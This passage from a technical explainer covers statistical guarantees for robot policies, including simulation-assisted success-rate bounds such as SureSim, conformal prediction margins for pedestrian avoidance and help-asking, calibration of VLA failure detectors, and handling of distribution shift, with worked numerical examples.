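(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n paired environments + (1/(n + N)) × Σ fᵢ over all n + N environments.

The first term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's average error. Suppose the company rebuilds 1,000 randomly drawn sites and the policy succeeds at 940 of them in simulation. The testers also send the real robot to 100 of these sites, with these results:

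| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 86 | 2 |
| Real failure | 7 | 5 |

At the 100 sites, the success rate is 88% in real trials and 93% in simulation, so the rectifier is −5 points. The simulated success rate across the full 1,000 sites is 94%, so the estimate is 94 − 5 = 89%. This is one point above the real result alone because the 100 sites were slightly harder in simulation than the full 1,000.

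The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the simulator is, because the paired sites are a random sample and the simulator's errors cancel. SureSim turns the estimate into a confidence interval using the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid for any number of trials.

### Why more simulation stops helping

With unlimited simulation, the only remaining uncertainty is in the rectifier, which depends on the n paired runs. Its variance is Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for real trials alone. Simulation therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do, which requires

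correlation between Y and f > ½ × (standard deviation of f) / (standard deviation of Y).

In the example, the correlation is 0.50, above the threshold of 0.39, so simulation helps a little. The standard error falls from 3.25 points to 2.99, about what 118 real deliveries would give without simulation. Unlimited simulated sites would lower it only to 2.96.

This limit applies even to an excellent simulator. Suppose a simulator correctly predicted all 200 outcomes in the company's original test, including the four failures, and its failure rate over unlimited simulated sites was 2%. The real failure rate can be higher than 2% only if the robot fails at some sites where the simulator predicts success. The testers found no such sites in 200, so the exact 95% bound on their share is 1.5%. The bound on the real failure rate is then 3.5%, compared with 4.5% from the real test alone.

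### The SureSim experiments

Badithela and colleagues first tested a diffusion policy, a neural network that generates movements by gradually refining random noise. They measured how well a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. They matched each real starting position with 20 simulated ones within a 2 cm square and averaged the simulated results to make the score less noisy. Each set of paired trials used 60 objects from their collection, to which they added as many as 700 simulated objects.

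The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. At 90% confidence, the average interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from real trials alone, and the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by more than 25%. Judging by the variances (0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences between real and simulated scores), the interval could have been about 28% narrower, but it was only 14% narrower. This is probably because a difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a score, and an interval valid for small samples has to allow for that.

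The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model that the team fine-tuned on seven objects. With four possible starting positions and about 2,100 additional simulations, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 20%. When the team left out the hardest position, the real robot's average score rose to 0.98, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation gave no benefit. The differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores (0.029 against 0.014). When a robot nearly always succeeds, there is little variation for a simulator to predict, so simulation may help least with the policies closest to deployment.

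The additional simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones. For π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. Under SureSim's assumptions, this gap comes from random sampling, so its estimate is near 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. If the additional objects are harder, the estimate is biased, and the confidence level does not account for that bias. The delivery company avoids this problem by drawing all 1,000 sites from one list.

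Badithela and colleagues checked that their intervals contain the true value as often as claimed, but only on artificial data and by treating one simulator setting as reality. *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (2026, not the N-SCORE paper with the same main title) compares estimates with a larger hardware test. In 300 real runs, the policy π0.5 grasped a letter-shaped object 65% of the time. Three sets of 20 real runs gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. Adding 1,000 simulated runs changed these estimates to 70%, 66% and 71%.

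Three sets are weak evidence of such a large gain. If the true standard deviation of the combined estimates were 7 points, three of them would fall this close together about one time in eight. The three estimates also share 1,000 simulations, so an error in the simulated average would move them all together.

### Control variates

SureSim subtracts the full simulated score. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use control variates, an older technique that first multiplies the simulated score by a number β. A weak simulator gets a β near zero and so has little influence. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

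(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)) × Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. The table shows how many real trials would match 100 paired ones if simulation were unlimited.

| Correlation | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Luo and colleagues tested both ends of this range. For self-driving cars in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, the correlation was above 0.9. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired events and 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real events. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance fell by only 0.3%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by about 6% overall.

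The best β and the variance are unknown, so the method estimates both from the paired trials. It then uses the estimated variance in Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an estimate can be far from the true value. The inequality is guaranteed to hold only with the true variance or a larger value, but an estimate from a small sample can be too low. Choosing β from the same trials also biases the result slightly.

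Badithela and colleagues tested control variates on artificial data with 100 pairs. As they added simulations, the intervals at the lower confidence levels contained the true value less often than claimed. At those levels, the method's intervals were narrower than SureSim's. At 99% confidence, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as claimed, but the method's Chebyshev intervals are more than three times as wide at 99% as at 90%.

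### Using a simulator only to choose the bets

A simulator can also help without paired runs. In the sequential test described earlier, the tester bet as though the robot's failure rate were 2%, and could instead take that number from a simulator. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), Chen and Weng prove that the resulting interval is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, because only real results change the tester's money. An inaccurate simulator leads to poor bets, which make the interval wider.

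Their later paper uses many simulators and shifts weight towards those that best match the real results so far. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of the methods they compared it with, or 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

### Video models as simulators

Building 3D models of every site or object is slow. A world model doesn't need them. It is a neural network that generates video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. The policy reacts to the generated images, so a new trial needs only initial camera images and an instruction.

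World models can be good at ranking policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared eight policies and ran more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six policies had a correlation of 0.983, with each policy tested in the same 90 real sessions.

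Other models err in the opposite direction, making tasks look easier than they are. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, although the comparison had only five real runs per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the problem to videos that show a task completed after a failed grasp. Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. Errors also build up over long tasks. In *RoboFQE* (2026), Deng, Shin and colleagues found an error of 54.4% for the best world model on their longest tasks, compared with 5.6% for a method that estimates performance from recorded data without generating video.

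None of these headline results is a confidence bound on real performance. They also do not show how much a world model would tighten such a bound, because that depends on the correlation between paired real and simulated trials of one policy, and these results give the correlation between average success rates across several policies. Suppose a robot fails at 10% of sites and a world model predicts failure at a different, random 10%. The predicted average is exactly right, but the predictions do not identify the difficult sites, so the model would not help SureSim.

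*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) compares predicted and actual outcomes trial by trial and reports that they agreed more than 80% of the time on average. If a policy succeeds half the time, 80% agreement means a correlation of about 0.6. But if it succeeds 90% of the time, random predictions with the same success rate would agree with the actual outcomes 82% of the time.

*The Flip Test* (2026) gives a reason to doubt trials simulated with video models. It tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical scenes with different outcomes, such as a stack of books that stands and one that collapses. The models often generated the same outcome for both scenes. These were not robot tasks, but a similarly small difference can decide whether a grasp succeeds.

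A company could still use a world model in place of the simulator in SureSim. The bound would be valid no matter how unrealistic the model's videos were, because the paired runs correct the average error, including mistakes in scoring the videos. The extra starting images would have to come from randomly drawn real sites, not from invented or edited scenes.

### Deciding whether a simulator is worth paying for

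Before building a simulator, the company can estimate how much one could help by sending the robot twice to each of a few dozen randomly drawn sites. If the two results often differ, much of the outcome is due to chance, which no simulator can predict. The highest correlation any simulator could reach with real results is the square root of the correlation between the two real runs. If the real runs have a correlation of 0.36, the limit is 0.6, and 100 paired trials could never be worth more than about 156 real ones.

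If the limit looks acceptable, the company can rebuild only those sites in the simulator and compare the variance of the real scores with the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores. In the 100-site example, these variances are 0.106 and 0.088, so 100 paired deliveries give at most the precision of about 121 real ones. At $200 per real delivery, the simulator would save at most $4,200, which would have to cover rebuilding the other 900 sites.

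A small pilot gives only a rough answer. With 30 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. If the robot fails at only 2% of sites, a 30-site pilot will record no failures more than half the time, and then it cannot show whether the simulator predicts them. The company can instead recreate in simulation some sites where the robot has already failed, along with similar sites where it succeeded. These sites are not a random sample, so they cannot count towards the certificate, but the simulator is not worth buying if its results fail to distinguish the two groups.

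The company should choose a method before the certification test and run that test at fresh sites, just as it should when choosing among policy versions. Badithela and colleagues also offer a version that lets the company compute one interval from real trials alone and another from real and simulated trials combined, then use the narrower one. This version assigns three quarters of the error probability to the combined interval and one quarter to the real-only interval.

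## Guarantees on single decisions during operation

The bounds described so far concern a policy's average performance, and the company computes them before the robot starts work. During operation, the robot must make individual decisions, such as how much room to leave a particular pedestrian or whether to continue a delivery that seems to be going wrong. Conformal prediction uses records of past errors to compute a margin, or a set of plausible answers, that contains the truth with a chosen probability.

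### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the delivery robot's software predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next five seconds. The predictions are sometimes wrong, so the robot should keep extra distance. The company wants that distance to be large enough in 90% of encounters.

1. Choose a score that measures how wrong a prediction was. Here it is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any moment in the five seconds.
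2. Compute the score for n calibration runs, which are randomly drawn encounters that played no part in training the predictor. The company records 99.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable probability of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, k is 90.
4. Use that score as the margin. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the robot stays 0.8 metres further from the predicted path than it otherwise would.

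Coverage here is the probability that the margin is large enough for the next encounter, and it follows from exchangeability alone. If the next encounter's score and the 99 calibration scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage.

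This argument holds however accurate the predictor is. A predictor that guessed at random would also get 90% coverage, but with a margin of several metres. The rank k cannot exceed n, so a finite margin requires at least 9 runs for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### An unlucky calibration set

The 90% is marginal coverage, meaning it averages over both the draw of the 99 calibration runs and the next encounter. But the company calibrates once and then uses the same 0.8-metre margin in thousands of encounters. If the 99 pedestrians happened to be unusually predictable, the margin will be too small for as long as the company uses it.

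If the scores are i.i.d. and have no ties, the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For the company this is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90%. Coverage lies between about 85% and 94% in nine out of ten calibrations, and is below 90% in about 46% of them. With 999 runs, nine out of ten calibrations give coverage between 88.4% and 91.5%.

A stricter alternative separates the two probabilities, as a failure-rate certificate does. This calibration-conditional guarantee states that, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration runs, the coverage in later use is at least 1 − α. The company takes the smallest rank r for which

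P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≤ r − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

For 99 runs, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the margin is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The 94th would give only 93.9% confidence. This is the same exact binomial calculation as in the acceptance test, with each error larger than the margin counted as a failure. The stricter margin's average coverage is 95%.

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) use this form for teams of robots. They compute one score per mission for each type of robot because the errors of robots on the same mission are usually related. For example, if at least four of five robots must track a target accurately, the mission's score is the second-largest error among the five.

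### Uneven coverage across situations

Both guarantees also average over the situations the robot meets. Suppose a tenth of its encounters are with children, who change direction more often than adults. The 0.8-metre margin could be large enough for 94% of adults but only 54% of children and still have 90% coverage overall.

Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 that, when situations vary continuously, no method can guarantee the company 90% coverage in every situation with useful margins unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. The calibration runs will almost certainly not include the exact combination of age, speed, light and street that the robot meets next, so the data cannot rule out that people behave quite differently in that situation. A margin guaranteed to work there anyway would have to allow for almost any movement.

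Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later studied a weaker requirement, which in this example could be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of encounters. The company can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%, because a group of that size with more than 10% misses would alone push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. This would require at least 199 calibration runs and probably a much larger margin. Barber and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better.

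Guarantees are easier to give for groups named in advance. The company can calibrate separately for adults and children, with at least nine runs of each for 90% coverage. If the robot's software decides who is a child, the guarantee applies to the people it classifies as children, including any short adults it misclassifies.

### Keeping clear of moving people

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built these margins into a robot's planner in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022). A neural network predicts the positions of nearby pedestrians, and the planner draws a circle around each predicted position with the conformal margin as its radius. The planner chooses a path outside the circles, the robot takes one step, and the prediction and planning repeat. If the planner can always find such a path, the robot keeps its safety distance throughout the run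 with the chosen probability.

A run involves many predictions, and one bad prediction can cause a collision. Lindemann and colleagues handle this with a union bound, dividing the acceptable miss probability α equally among the T steps of the run, just as the company divided its error probability among 20 policy versions. Each step then needs much higher coverage, and therefore more data. The table compares the smallest number of calibration runs that gives a finite margin under this method and under one that uses a single score for the whole run.

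| Coverage of the whole run | One score per run | Union bound, 20 steps | Union bound, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 199 | 599 |
| 95% | 19 | 399 | 1,199 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,999 | 5,999 |

In the first simulation, a robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps. With a 95% target and 2,000 calibration runs, the margins held at every step in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, so they were larger than necessary. Replanning at every step, instead of following the first plan to the end, reduced the average cost of the robot's path from 414 to 367.

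In the second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians over 60 steps. With 1,500 calibration runs, dividing α by 60 would have meant using the largest recorded error as the margin. The researchers divided by 30 instead because they had little data, so the union bound supports only 90% coverage over the full run, not 95%. They also used the smallest margin from any time step for each look-ahead distance, which their theorem does not allow for. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 test runs. Those runs, treated as an ordinary test of a finished policy, give an exact 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the violation rate, which is better evidence about this simulated junction than the theorem provides.

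The worked example avoided the union bound by using each run's largest error as its score. If whole runs are exchangeable, so are their largest errors, and the ranking argument covers every step at once. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) gives short proofs of both the union-bound and largest-error approaches.

A disadvantage is that the margin is the same at every step, although predictions usually get worse further ahead. The company can correct this by dividing each error by a typical error for that step, as long as it chooses these weights using separate data. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) finds suitable weights by optimisation. In simulations of pedestrians and of an F-16 aircraft, its regions were tighter than those from a union bound. The gain was larger for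 the pedestrians, probably because their prediction errors included more extreme values, which a union bound has to cover.

The planner's guarantee also assumes that pedestrians do not react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Each time the robot's plan changes, they enlarge the margin by the maximum amount the change could shift the pedestrians' paths, which requires a known limit on how strongly people react. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges.

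Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a calibration-conditional guarantee, but they calculate it with a Hoeffding-type formula that replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 90% coverage at 95% confidence, this formula requires at least 150 calibration runs, while the exact binomial rule requires 29.

Conformal margins can also be smaller than those in existing safety rules. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts how a person near a robot arm will move. On recorded human motion, the person left the predicted region in 0.016% of cases, compared with 0.68% for regions based on a normal distribution. The regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the safety standard ISO 13855, which assumes a maximum speed for human movement. The test left out recordings in which people moved faster than that maximum, so the 0.016% rate does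 not cover sudden lunges.

Some papers claim stronger guarantees than their error margins support. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026), a learned controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16, and a filter changes the throttle when the predicted airspeed, plus or minus an error margin, extends outside the permitted band. Under the most severe disturbances, the aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs with the filter and 12 of 20 without it. Beirami and Islam call this a strong probabilistic safety guarantee. But their margin covers the one-step prediction error with only 70% probability, and only in undisturbed flight, while the filter looks six steps ahead. Over six steps, the 30% miss probabilities add up to more than 100%, so a union bound guarantees nothing. The 19 successes in 20 runs support an exact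 95% lower bound of 78% on the success rate under those disturbances.

### Asking for help

Conformal prediction also works when the answer is a choice from a list. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that rely on a language model to interpret instructions. If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one. Their system, KnowNo, decides when to ask:

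1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a probability. The score is one minus the probability of the correct option.
3. The researchers calibrate on 400 scenarios with known correct answers, which gives a cut-off probability.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

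If the set contains the correct option and the person answers correctly, the robot will choose the right action. The set's coverage is therefore a lower bound on the rate of correct plans. For tasks with several steps, the score uses the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step, so each task still has one score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible when decisions come in sequence, and scoring whole tasks is one way to avoid this problem.

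Ren and colleagues use the calibration-conditional guarantee at 99% confidence. With 400 scenarios, guaranteeing 85% coverage at that confidence requires aiming for average coverage of about 89%.

In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences. The target success rate was 75%. The robot made a correct plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, but it asked for help in 92%. Without help, it planned correctly in only 41%.

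In a second experiment, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. It chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses, and it often could not. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of the question, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

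A robot could meet any target by always asking for help, so later work has tried to reduce the number of requests. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller prediction sets and then calibrates it in the usual way. It reports substantially fewer help requests under the same coverage guarantee.

### Failure detectors for vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Such policies can attempt many tasks but often fail at unfamiliar ones, so researchers add a failure detector that can stop the robot or call a person.

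*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to read the VLA policy's internal activity and produce a failure score at each step. An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold that changes during the run. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets this threshold so that a new successful run stays below it at every step with probability 1 − α. On tasks the detector had not seen in training, a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, averaged over four simulated benchmarks. This measure uses the highest score in the run, so a score that rises only after the failure has happened can still improve the result.

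This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because no failed runs enter the calibration. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

The paper describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which a reader could easily mistake for the probability that the alarm is right. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones. If half of all runs fail, about 89% of alarms are right. If the same detector were used on a delivery robot that fails at 2% of sites, about 14% of alarms would be right.

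Several 2026 detectors use the same kind of calibration. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold on successful runs from familiar tasks, and *SAFECAST* (2026) extends SAFE to conditions that differ from training. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses constant thresholds because its real-world runs vary greatly in length. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, so if each threshold allows 5% false alarms, the combination could produce up to 10%. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that signals from inside the policy are the easiest to obtain but relate only indirectly to task performance.

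*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bounds both false alarms and missed failures. Its detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of each failed run before the failure became apparent. Calibration then looks for a threshold that simultaneously meets, with 90% confidence, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of failures detected in time. If it finds none, it reports that the detector cannot meet these targets.

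The researchers trained and calibrated the detector 14 times on a simulated benchmark, splitting the tasks into familiar and unfamiliar in ten different ways. Depending on the target, calibration found no suitable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. In the remaining runs, both targets always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee does not apply, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of these runs and the early-detection target in 57–90%.

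With only 7 to 10 repetitions left, the perfect record is weak evidence, because a method that met its targets 80% of the time would succeed in ten out of ten about 11% of the time. Ordinary conformal calibration guarantees its false-alarm target only on average over calibration sets, so it should miss the target in nearly half of them, just as the pedestrian margin did. It met the target in 57–71% of repetitions on familiar tasks, which is consistent with that guarantee, although Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that the method can give a false sense of safety. A user who wants the target to hold for one particular detector needs the stricter guarantee.

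Bounding the rate of missed failures also requires examples of failure. A conformal bound of 10% needs at least nine failed runs, and a delivery robot that fails at 2% of sites would need about 450 deliveries to produce them.

### Missed warnings and crashes

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system for use when there are few failures to learn from. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops each run when it looks unsafe. The program stores the robot's state at that point. In later runs, it warns when the robot's state is too similar to a stored one, also taking into account how similar it is to states from safe runs.

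Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold. The program measures the distance from each stored unsafe state to its nearest neighbour among the others and takes the usual order statistic of those distances. The researchers prove that they can use the same states as examples and for calibration, without setting any aside. With 25 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

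Two statements follow, where β is the probability that a run becomes unsafe:

P(no warning, given that the run becomes unsafe) ≤ α

P(the run becomes unsafe without a warning) ≤ α × β

In one simulation, a quadcopter flew towards a goal among obstacles unknown to its controller and crashed in 52% of runs. With α set at 20%, at most 10.4% of runs (20% of 52%) should end in a crash without a warning. Like the basic pedestrian margin, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

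Neither statement bounds how often the quadcopter crashes. A warning counts as a success even if it comes at the moment the person would have stopped the run, when it may be too late to avoid the obstacle. A person who stops runs early gives the system more time but also makes it more cautious. In a test with camera images, one of the researchers, the only annotator, judged 45 of 200 simulated flights to be unsafe. The guarantee for that system applies to flights that this person would have stopped.

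To reduce crashes, the robot has to respond effectively to a warning. Feldman and colleagues added a backup controller that steers towards an earlier safe flight whenever the planned path enters the suspected unsafe region. With α at 10%, crashes fell from 52% to 14% of runs (7 out of 50). If every warning had prevented a crash, the rate should have been at most about 5.2%, and a system with that rate would crash seven or more times in 50 runs only about 1.5% of the time. Across 20 repetitions of the whole procedure, with 500 runs at each setting of α, Feldman and colleagues report crash rates roughly equal to αβ. They call this a heuristic guarantee because it depends on the backup controller working.

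They also tried simply forbidding the original controller from entering the suspected region, and the quadcopter crashed in 32% of runs, mostly at the corners of obstacles. The stored states showed where the original controller had trouble, but the restriction sent the quadcopter elsewhere.

A company that wants a bound on the probability of a crash can treat the policy, the warning system and the backup controller as one policy and test it in fresh environments. For the quadcopter, 7 crashes in 50 runs give an exact 95% upper bound of about 25%.

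## When deployment differs from the environments that were sampled

Suppose the company tested its delivery robot in spring and wants to keep using it in November. The 4.5% certificate applies only to the spring distribution. A new test at fresh sites in November would give a valid new bound, but the company would have to repeat it after every change in conditions. It could instead assume a limit on the change, reweight the spring data, watch for failures above the certified rate, or adjust its safety margins during operation. All four alternatives need information that the spring test did not provide.

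### Assuming a limit on the change

Majumdar and colleagues extend their PAC-Bayes bound to any new environment distribution D′ whose divergence from the sampled distribution D is at most a chosen number B. They use the KL divergence again, here the average of ln(D′/D) over environments drawn from D′. The calculation has two steps:

1. Compute the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound c on the cost under D.
2. Find the largest c′ for which kl(c′, c) ≤ B. This is the bound under D′.

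The second step works because, on this measure, a robot's failure rate cannot change by more than its environments do. The step also applies to a bound from a separate test.

A simulated wheeled robot steered between cylinders with radii from 0.1 to 1.1 metres. The training distribution favoured small cylinders, while the new distribution made every radius equally likely. The average radius rose by 11 centimetres, or 41% of the robot's radius, and the KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819. All bounds in the table hold with 99% confidence.

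| Training environments | Ordinary bound, original cylinders | Robust bound, B = 0.0819 | True failure rate of the robust policy, larger cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

With 5,000 environments, the ordinary bound of 7.0% would almost certainly be false for the larger cylinders, where even a policy trained on them failed 7.9% of the time. The robust bound is true but more than twice the actual failure rate, and more data would not eliminate the difference. If a policy fails in 5.4% of the original environments, a limit of 0.0819 gives a bound of about 16.6% even with unlimited data, because the bound has to cover every distribution within the limit, including those that put more weight on the environments where the robot fails.

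The researchers could calculate 0.0819 because they had written both distributions, but the delivery company knows neither of its own. Suppose it knows that rain will affect 50% of deliveries in November, compared with 10% in spring, and that nothing else will change. The divergence is then 0.51, and the 4.5% bound rises to about 37%. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. No situation becomes more than five times as common, so the failure rate is at most five times 4.5%, or about 23%.

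If November also brings snow, which had no chance of appearing in the spring test, the divergence is infinite, so no choice of B is large enough. The company could try to estimate the divergence from November data, but if those data include deliveries, it could use them to compute a new bound directly.

### Reweighting the old data

When the company knows how the mix of situations has changed, it can reweight its calibration scores to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) gives each score a weight proportional to its likelihood ratio, which is the situation's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one.

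Suppose children made up 10% of the encounters used to set the robot's pedestrian margin, and the company now wants to operate near a school where they make up 40%. Each child's score gets a weight of 4, and each adult's gets a weight of 2/3. The new margin is the smallest one for which the scores at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the next encounter, whose score the calculation treats as infinite.

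Reweighting makes the data less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage varies more between calibration sets and describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². With 10 children and 89 adults, the 99 calibration runs have an effective sample size of about 49.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Guarantees for one particular calibration set can be much more demanding. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the likelihood ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else, as it would be if the group grew from 0.05% to 1.05% of encounters. A bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively makes the calibration set 21 times smaller, while the rule of thumb gives a reduction of only about 17%.

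The company can reweight a failure-rate certificate by discarding some of the test results. In an earlier example, apartment blocks were 10% of addresses but received half of all parcels. If 20 of the 200 test sites were blocks, the company can keep all 20 and keep each of the other 180 with probability 1/9. This leaves about 40 sites that represent parcels instead of addresses. Even if the robot succeeded at all 40, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 7.2%.

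All of this assumes that the company knows the likelihood ratio and that the relation between situations and outcomes has not changed, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The second assumption requires children near the school to be as predictable as children elsewhere. If those near the school tend to run in groups, the reweighted margin may be too small.

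The company can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old encounters from new ones. This requires recordings from the new area but no record of what happened next. But the confidence level doesn't cover errors in the estimate, and the classifier can use only what the sensors record. Black ice, for example, may lengthen the robot's stopping distance without changing the camera image.

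### Detecting a change from the robot's failures

If the robot fails much more often than its certified bound allows, conditions have probably become worse. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) base a test on this idea in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They use a form of PAC-Bayes that bounds the cost of a single policy drawn from the mixture, because only one policy runs in the new conditions.

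Write U for the certified bound and c for the average cost over n new environments. If c is above U, let τ = c − U. Provided that U is a true bound and conditions are no worse than before, the chance of an average cost this high is at most

exp(−2nτ²).

The test raises an alarm when this number is below a chosen level, such as 5%. A second version uses confidence intervals and limits the total false-alarm rate, including the chance that the certificate was wrong. Both versions can also report that conditions are no worse than before, or that the result is unknown.

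The researchers trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, with a certified failure rate of at most 10%, then gave it bowls. The test raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real robot. However, the team plotted the result after every grasp, and the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the number of trials is fixed in advance.

This test has the advantage of rarely flagging harmless changes. In one simulated setting, rearranging the obstacles hardly changed a drone's average cost. Two standard detectors, which look for unusual outputs from the policy's network, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the test by Farid and colleagues flagged 0.1%. Their test also detected strong wind from a fan, even though the wind could not appear in the policy's depth images.

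However, it missed a real deterioration when the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles. Ten flights with the real drone were not enough to raise an alarm, and the calculated probability fell only to 19%. The delivery company would face similar delays. The table shows how many deliveries the company would need to raise an alarm if the robot's observed failure rate matched its new true rate. The last column uses an exact binomial calculation instead of the formula.

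| New failure rate | Deliveries needed, exp(−2nτ²) | Deliveries needed, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 | 15 |
| 10% | about 500 | 70 |
| 4% | no reliable detection | no reliable detection |

At a failure rate of 10%, the formula would raise an alarm only after about 50 failed deliveries, and the exact calculation after 7. If the rate doubled from 2% to 4%, it would still be below the certified 4.5%, so neither calculation could reliably detect the change. To check after every delivery, the company would need a sequential test, which usually takes longer.

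The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. To declare conditions no worse than before, the test compares recent failures with a lower bound on the original failure rate. For 4 failures in 200 deliveries, that bound is about 0.7%, and the formula would then require more than 30,000 deliveries without a failure.

Farid and colleagues describe their false-alarm limit as a limit on the probability that conditions are unchanged when the test raises an alarm. But as with the failure detectors described earlier, the theorem limits how often false alarms occur, not the share of alarms that are false.

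### Adjusting the margin during operation

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how conditions change. Their method adjusts a conformal margin after each prediction, once the robot has seen whether the margin was large enough. If α is the target miss rate, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

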